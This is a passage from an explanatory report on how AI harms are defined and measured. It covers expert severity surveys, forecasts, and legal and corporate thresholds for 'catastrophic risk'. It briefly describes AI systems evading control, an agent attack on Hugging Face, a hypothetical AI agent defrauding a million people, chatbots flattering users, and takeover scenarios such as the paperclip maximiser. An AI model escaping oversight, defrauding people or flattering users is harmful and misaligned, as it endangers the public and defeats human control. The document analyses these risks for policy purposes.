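Greaves also imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as great as in human extinction, but it would not be permanent. Greaves suggests a definition might reasonably exclude this case, because it is unrealistic and the outcomes that worry researchers would last. Under a definition that requires permanence, vast suffering counts as an existential catastrophe only if it continues indefinitely, though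 a shorter period could matter just as much morally.

Loss of purpose is a much milder possibility. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In this scenario, AI becomes better than people at art, research and every other activity that gives them a sense of purpose. Everyone is safe and materially comfortable, but many feel that nothing they do matters.

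A loss of purpose would be a macro-level harm if it spread through a society. It could be existential only if purpose were a large part of what makes human life valuable and people could never recover it. Grey and Segerie suggest that people might find new purposes by working with AI, or reserve some activities for humans. Chess players still enjoy the game although computers beat them easily, so permanent loss seems far from certain.

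### The charge of speculation

A sceptic could accept these definitions and still object to listing existential risks beside fraud and discrimination. Micro-level harms have identifiable victims, and economists can look for macro-level harms in payroll data, but existential risks exist only as scenarios. Turchin and Denkenberger collected several dozen of these scenarios and left their relative probabilities to later research. A long list does not make any of them likely, and placing them beside documented harms can give the impression that the evidence for both is equally good.

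Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. He says that most of the existential risk in the coming century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" whose probabilities nobody can calculate rigorously. But he argues that a risk can be hard to measure without being negligible, partly because a reassuring analysis might itself be wrong. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the study has a serious flaw. If the disaster's true chance would then be one in 100, the flaw alone contributes:

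1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

That is 10,000 times the study's estimate. The calculation is a good reason to distrust extreme confidence that AI is safe, but it can't show that the danger is high, because the chance of a flaw is also a guess.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that people have overhyped many technologies, including cryptocurrency, but argues that AI is different because it could replace human labour in general. It bases this on what AI can already do. In mid-2023, the best models did only slightly better than guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions, but since early 2025, many have outperformed human experts. A senior Google engineer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, took an hour to produce a prototype of a system her team had spent a year exploring. Anthropic then built another product, Cowork, in under two weeks, with Claude Code writing most of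 the code.

Such results make the early steps towards loss of control much less speculative, because AI is already helping to build AI products. Parts of older scenarios have also come true. Turchin and Denkenberger predicted malicious programs that could read someone's email and convincingly imitate a normal message. Language models can now do this easily.

The recent cases involving AI agents and cybersecurity in Atherton's list also provide some evidence. They show how agents and their safeguards fail in practice, but none permanently removed human control. The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest against the last steps of the argument, in which AI systems gain enough power to resist correction and people never find a way to take that power back.

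## A five-step severity scale and what 272 experts did with it

There are no records of existential catastrophes to count, and the records of smaller AI harms have large gaps, so researchers who want to compare risks of very different sizes often ask experts for estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a team led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, on a single severity scale.

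### The scale

The scale has five steps, and each step has a separate definition for each of ten kinds of harm. The team adapted the kinds of harm from the framework that CSET developed for recording incidents, which did not grade severity, and drew on later work by the researcher Simon Mylius for the steps. Four of the ten kinds show how it works:

| Step | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
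|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None; minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | No impact, or minor violations | No breach, or a contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and weakened institutions | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
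| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

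The other six include environmental damage and human rights violations. All ten match the original categories of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker.

The steps do not correspond to the micro, macro and existential levels. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, which would make them severe on this scale, although the harm was micro-level. The top step ranges from macro-level disasters, such as a loss of $100 billion, to human extinction, so an expert who fears the loss and an expert who fears extinction give the same answer.

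The financial column also has a gap. "Severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no step. The top step originally started at $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey found this too low, and some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold and decided against adding a sixth step, which would have made the survey more work to complete. One expert later asked which step to choose for a loss in the gap.

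Any scale that puts deaths and money side by side also sets an exchange rate between them, even if nobody intends it. Here "severe" starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, while "catastrophic" starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion:

$100,000,000 / 100 deaths = $1,000,000 per death

$100,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 deaths = $100,000 per death

At the first rate, a financial catastrophe would have to cost $1 trillion. The privacy column is even odder, because a breach of data on 1.5 million people counts as severe, while an accident that kills 99 people counts as only substantial. The team acknowledges that the definitions at each step may not be equivalent, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

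### Three rounds of answers

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. As few as 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in AI's lack of transparency.

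For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among the five steps according to how likely they thought each step was by 2030, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their current work but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Suppose an expert gives a risk 5 points for negligible harm, 10 for minor, 35 for substantial, 30 for severe and 20 for catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the average severity is:

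(5 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 35 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 3.5

Another expert who splits the points equally between substantial and severe also gets an average of 3.5 but sees no chance of catastrophe. The two measures can therefore rank the same risks differently.

### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

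| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm by any route, including misuse, accidents and AI systems that pursue their own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

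The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong the experts might be. The severity scores are so close that the order of the five means little. The ranking also depends on the measure used. Misalignment is not among the five, but the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than that of false information.

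Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These reductions are hard to interpret. The team described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another strict licensing. Risks with a high starting figure also had more room to fall.

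The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and to the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert who disagreed about the developers compared them to knife manufacturers, who would make only blunt knives if they were held more responsible for stabbings than the attackers were.

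### What the percentages do not mean

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) took the highest figures to mean that AI had about a 20% chance of acquiring dangerous weapons abilities, or of doing harm on a scale "that could kill millions", within five years. The scale does not support this reading. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data, experts were to use the highest applicable step if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A cyberattack that killed 20 people and cost $150 billion would be substantial for deaths but catastrophic for financial loss, so it would count as catastrophic. An unknown share of the 21% therefore refers to catastrophes with few deaths or none.

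The top step can be fairly easy to reach when harm is measured in money. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing. Other experts wrote that fraud and cyberattacks had already passed the catastrophic threshold, which they put at $20 billion a year, presumably because that comes to $100 billion over five years. These experts were adding up losses that people and companies already suffer, many of them micro-level.

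It was also unclear what to compare the harm with. One expert described a statistical estimate of kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. How many deaths the estimate causes depends on what doctors would have used instead.

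Nor can anyone combine the 18 risks into a single chance of catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The team warns against that conclusion, because it did not ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". At the other extreme, if the same event caused every catastrophe, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 21%.

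These percentages describe what experts believe, not how often such catastrophes happen. Experts can base cybercrime estimates on recorded losses, but there is no comparable record for misalignment. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and an average can hide that disagreement. If eight experts put the chance at 5% and two put it at 80%, the average is 20%, even though none of them gave that estimate.

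The sample may also have leaned towards people who worry about AI. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people in trackable recruitment channels completed the survey. AI specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

### A tournament with much lower estimates

An earlier project produced figures that look irreconcilable with these. Hadshar describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions, and 89 were experts on various risks. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and had incentives to be accurate.

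In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause one by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The highest Delphi figure, 21.5%, is about 60 times the AI experts' estimate and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' estimate.

Much of this gap could come from the definition. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi threshold of a million deaths. Nobody knows how quickly AI disasters become less likely as they get larger. A disaster 800 times as deadly would be about 28 times less likely if likelihood is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, and 800 times less likely if it is inversely proportional to the number itself.

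21.5% / 28 ≈ 0.8%

21.5% / 800 ≈ 0.03%

The AI experts' 0.35% lies between these results, so the definition alone could explain the entire gap between them and the Delphi panel. The superforecasters' 0.01% is lower than both results. But the calculation starts too high, because the 21.5% includes catastrophes that reach the top step through financial losses or harm to privacy or democracy. If only a third of the 21.5% referred to more than a million deaths, the second assumption would give about 0.009%, close to the superforecasters' figure.

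This shows only that the estimates could be compatible, not that the two groups would agree if they answered the same question. The two groups might still disagree, because the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters used the same definition and their estimates differed by a factor of 35.

Another forecast supports the idea that the threshold matters a great deal. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, sets the threshold at only 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The combined forecast was 25%, but only 37 people contributed.

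The choice of average also matters, because the Delphi team reported means and the tournament reported medians. In the example of ten experts whose mean was 20%, the median would be 5%. The difference in time frame, however, should have made the tournament's estimates higher, because the tournament covered about eight years and the Delphi study covered five.

AI also changed between the two projects. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated the AI progress that followed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up by the tournament's organisers, checked 38 questions whose answers had become known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

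The follow-up is only weak evidence that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of catastrophe, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it will not kill 800 million people by 2030.

### Harms without a column

The Delphi team also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and power centralisation came second, with 24%. Overreliance, which means trusting or depending on AI too much, came 8th, although it ranked 20th of the 24 risks by average severity.

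Part of the difference may come from who answered. Every expert could choose overreliance as a concern, but only those who claimed to know about it rated its severity. The scale probably also contributed, because none of its ten columns covers psychological harm or the loss of people's own judgement. The incident tracker's scale now includes psychological and epistemic harm.

A lawyer who files a brief with citations invented by a chatbot can easily cost a client $10,000, which counts as minor harm on the scale. But if doctors rely on AI for so long that they can no longer make a diagnosis without it, there is little to rate on the scale until the system fails, because no patient has died and nobody has lost money. One expert worried about this kind of gradual loss, which reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI.

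The possible suffering of AI systems fits the scale even less well, because all ten columns were designed around people, their institutions and their surroundings. The team told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. One expert was more than 99.999% sure there was no such risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the harm might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. An average severity near "negligible" would hide the second half of that answer. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to treat its low rating as evidence that the risk is unimportant.

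## Where laws and AI companies draw the line for catastrophe

The Delphi team's severity scale creates no legal duties, but a statute's definition of catastrophe determines what companies must assess and report and, under some proposals, whether a government can stop a model. Most American definitions require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. European law uses broader descriptions without such figures, and OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths.

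### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" through five conditions, all of which must hold:

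1. There is "a foreseeable and material risk" of harm. The law gives no minimum probability, and the harm need not have happened yet.
2. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment, would "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
3. The harm would be "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property".
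4. The harm would arise "from a single incident".
5. In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things: give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

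If a terrorist used a model's expert help to make nerve gas that seriously injured 60 commuters, the harm would be large enough to meet the law's definition even if nobody died. The incident would not count if the model had only repeated instructions that anyone could find in a library, because the law excludes information that is already public in a similar form. An attack by a criminal who uses a model to write malicious code may also fall outside the definition if the criminal directs the attack personally, because a human is then supervising.

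Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the definition does not ban anything. The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower than the threshold for catastrophic risk. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a model and one person is hurt, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death.

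### New York and the House bill

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold for deaths than California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An amendment in March 2026 adopted California's figures and single-incident condition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

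Law firms describe one detail of the definition of catastrophic risk differently. Wiley says a model that evades control counts only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which would make the definition partly circular. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the New York and California definitions as the same.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would apply nearly the same definition nationally. It adds cyber weapons to the list, so a model that gave human hackers help they could not find publicly would count. It also excludes falls in share prices from property losses, so if an AI-run attack destroyed $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lost $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

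*Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis of the bill, notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but the government could act against a model only when the risk was catastrophic. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the government would have to prove its case at a hearing.

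### The European Union's definitions

The best-known part of the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and most other uses face few new duties. The tiers do not measure the scale of harm, so a bank's loan-scoring system is high-risk even if it wrongs only one applicant.

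A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models and the "systemic risk" they can pose. Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on a model.

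The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but that figure measures computing, not harm.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" starts much lower. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

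- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is therefore enough for a serious incident, so the term includes many micro-level harms.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The American definitions do not list manipulation as a cause. Even the EU code, though, leaves out much of the lawful, everyday influence that concerns Sweden's National Board of Trade, because it focuses on the most capable models.

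### What the companies count as severe

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and attach safeguards to each threshold. Some also specify how much harm the company is trying to prevent.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even $200 billion would be 200 times California's financial threshold. OpenAI also considers whether the harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy when it chooses which capabilities to track. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

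Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applied them to devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe" harm without giving a number. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and systems that might undermine human control.

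These company definitions do not replace the legal ones. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as California defines the term. A company that prepared only for losses of $200 billion would overlook many of the risks the law requires it to assess.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

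Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's broader policy proposal from June had a fourth category, AI that speeds up AI development. That category is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model.

Most of the criticism concerned the procedure. The main complaint in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not also tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

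Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The bill would also override some state laws and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Critics therefore argued that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Critics also found the thresholds too high. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently "isn't really a problem". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed that they were too high, and called them a compromise between industry and people worried about AI. It argued that the balance of power had since shifted, citing the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke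 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Mowshowitz also rejected Anthropic's comparison with emergency orders for workplace and chemical hazards, because some mistakes with advanced AI could be permanent. The government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. This is a better objection to the word "imminent" than to the number 50. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone release a virus that kills a million people within the next five years:

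1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

A court might not consider this imminent, although it would probably accept that a cyberattack likely to injure 51 hospital patients next week was.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken its threshold from California law and that the threshold would not remove companies' liability for smaller harms. He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

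There is a reasonable case for a fixed number, because companies can know in advance which risks the law covers and an official cannot call a model catastrophic simply because its developer has annoyed the government. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the House bill's thresholds are probably as low as its sponsors think they can get away with, but supports them because they apply to everyone. The exact number matters less than TechSpot's joke suggests, because a regulator has to judge a future risk, and nobody can predict whether a biological attack would kill 49 people or 51.

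The FRONTIER Act, which the same critics prefer, also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The important difference between the bills is who can stop a model and how much they have to prove first.

A fixed number does age badly. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years' time will buy only what about $744 million buys today:

$1,000,000,000 / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $744,000,000

The financial threshold would therefore become easier to reach, while the number of deaths required would stay the same. From 2027, SB 53 requires an annual review of which models and developers the law should cover, but not of how it defines catastrophic risk.

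In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block some models, subject to challenge in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

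By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text, so there was no definition of catastrophe to compare. Cruz had said the aim was to address biological or nuclear threats, a narrower scope than the House bill's. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who broke the rules. Any bill this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

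### Two ways to lose $2 billion

The table compares the definitions. Those of the companies come from the dated versions of their frameworks.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single event or cumulative | Causes that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property loss | Single incident | Help with mass-casualty weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control |
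| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Single incident | Nearly the same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Same as California | Same, but without lost share value | Single incident | California's causes, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Risk must be imminent | Biological weapon, cyberattack, escape from control |
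| EU "systemic risk" (in force) | No number | No number | Either | Any risk specific to high-impact capabilities |
| EU "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | Incident or malfunction | Any AI incident or malfunction that leads to the harm |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate or irremediable harm | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement |
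| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Harm that a model directly causes |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | No number | No number | Not specified | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of control |

Suppose a frontier model writes an update for the software that most US airlines use for bookings. An engineer approves the update, but it contains a bug, and the system fails nationwide for two days. Nobody dies, but the airlines lose $2 billion. That loss, all from one incident, is twice California's financial threshold.

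It would still not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. The House bill and Anthropic's draft would exclude it for the same reason. If the model had instead attacked the airlines without human oversight and destroyed $2 billion of their equipment and data, the harm would meet SB 53's definition. Lost ticket sales might not count, because a court would have to decide whether they were a loss of "property".

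In the EU, the failed update might count as a serious incident if the losses were serious harm to property. The disruption probably would not qualify, since the airlines recovered in two days and the law requires the disruption to be irreversible. Whether the update counted as a systemic risk would depend on whether the failure came from the model's advanced capabilities or an ordinary bug. The loss would be at most 1% of the amount OpenAI counts as severe. On the Delphi scale, the failure would be severe but not catastrophic.

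Now suppose an AI agent, running without supervision, tricks a million people into paying $400 a year for a worthless insurance policy. After five years, each victim has lost $2,000:

1,000,000 × $2,000 = $2,000,000,000

This time the cause fits California's definition, which includes theft by false pretences. But the definition also requires a single incident. If each sale is a separate incident, the largest loss is $2,000, which is 500,000 times too small. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that the whole fraud was one, but this would be hard to defend for a million sales over five years. The harm would also fail OpenAI's test because it is too small, it is gradual, and the company could repay its victims.

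The EU's definition of systemic risk is more flexible because it does not require a single event. But it would apply only if the fraud depended on a model's high-impact capabilities, and a regulator would still have to notice the pattern. Ordinary fraud laws would apply everywhere, so the agent's operator would still be responsible. The victims would not, however, benefit from the rules on catastrophic risk, which are meant to make developers look for a danger before it causes harm.

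One solution would be to add up all the losses from the same model over a set period. The fraud costs $400 million over one year, which is under the threshold, but $2 billion over five years, which exceeds it. A longer period would include more gradual harms but make it harder to show that one model had caused them all.

### How far the legal threshold is from extinction

The catastrophes that these laws are meant to prevent are mostly macro-level, such as a biological attack on a city or a cyberattack that disables a power grid. The lowest qualifying cases can even be micro-level, since 51 deaths in one attack need not disable an economy or an institution. Human extinction would kill about 157 million times as many people:

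8,000,000,000 / 51 ≈ 157,000,000

A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to prevent disasters, because a developer that watches for attacks that could kill 51 people should also notice many that could kill millions. But a "catastrophic risk" in law is usually far smaller than an existential one, so a news report that a model poses a catastrophic risk does not imply that humanity is in danger.

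The definitions can also miss an existential catastrophe. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone or damaging property, they would have evaded human control, one of California's listed causes. But the takeover would not meet the state's threshold for harm unless a court treated it as a loss of property worth more than $1 billion. The EU's code covers this case because it lists loss of control as a systemic risk without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

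## How harms move from one level to another

The insurance fraud and the failed airline update each cost $2 billion, but the fraud built up from a million small losses, while the update's damage spread from a single fault. Harm can also grow because repeated shocks use up the resources needed to recover. Damage to a whole economy can also harm individuals who have never used AI.

### Adding up

*TASRA* gives lead in food as an example of harm that adds up. A trace of lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but years of such meals can damage a person's mental health. If a whole population eats them, institutions that depend on mentally healthy people can break down too.

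Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that everyday use of chatbots could do similar damage through flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy. Suppose 10 million people each ask a chatbot five questions a day, and one answer in 1,000 leaves the user slightly surer of something false:

5 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 1.8 such answers per user per year

10,000,000 × 1.8 = 18 million such answers per year

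No user would notice two bad answers a year, but 18 million of them could harm a society, depending on how they combine. If the errors are random, many will cancel out, and people will forget or correct some of the rest. But if the chatbot tends to agree with whatever each user already believes, opinions on both sides will harden. Li and colleagues propose these mechanisms as things to investigate and don't assume that repeated use is harmful.

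### Cascading

In a cascade, one failure causes others in whatever is connected to it. Suppose five power lines supply a city. Each carries 100 megawatts and can carry at most 120. If one line fails, the other four have to share the whole load:

500 / 4 = 125 megawatts each

That overloads them, so they fail too and the city loses power. If each line had been carrying 95 megawatts, the remaining four would have carried about 119 each, and the city would have kept its power.

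Errors can spread between AI systems that use one another's output. If one program misreads a delivery record and others use the result to order stock, set prices and book lorries, the orders, prices and bookings will be wrong too. A model that many firms share can also fail at all of them at once, as in the example of the ten employers.

### Weakening

Repeated shocks can leave a society less able to deal with the next one. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points to Covid-19 in the UK, which at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity. A series of disasters can also cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well.

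Suppose a hospital group keeps 100 days of emergency staff time in reserve. Each cyberattack uses up 30 days, and the group can rebuild 10 days a month. If attacks come every three months, the reserve recovers fully each time. If they come every month, the reserve is down to 10 days after the fourth attack and has recovered only to 20 when the fifth arrives. The fifth attack is no worse than the first, but the hospitals have to turn patients away. The outcome depends on whether damage comes faster than people can repair it.

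### From the whole society back to individuals

Macro-level changes can also harm individuals. In one of Chin's pathways, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers, until many people can no longer afford basic necessities.

Someone can suffer this kind of harm without losing a job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a retired teacher has a pension of $2,000 a month and spends $1,500 on rent, food and electricity. If competition from AI companies raises those costs by half, she needs $2,250 a month, which is more than her pension. No AI system made a decision about her, so her hardship would probably never appear in an incident database.

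Harm can also reinforce itself. In another fictional story from *TASRA*, employers use an algorithm that predicts whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate more unemployed people and arrest more of them. The algorithm learns from the arrests, which makes it even harder for these people to find jobs.

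### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks whether smaller harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" hypothesis, one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the standard example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes computers, factories and power plants because they help it do so. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nobody is strong enough to stop the AI.

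Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems together cause a disaster that none of them could cause alone. Their smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and other systems for years, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

Kasirzadeh compares the two using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The analysis follows a disturbance through four stages. In the power-line example, a line fails (the initial disturbance), its load moves to the other lines (propagation), each further failure increases the load on those that remain (amplification), and the city loses power (a transition to a different state). In the paperclip case, the disturbance has one source and reaches almost everything. In the accumulative case, disturbances start in many places, affect particular parts of society and then make one another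 worse.

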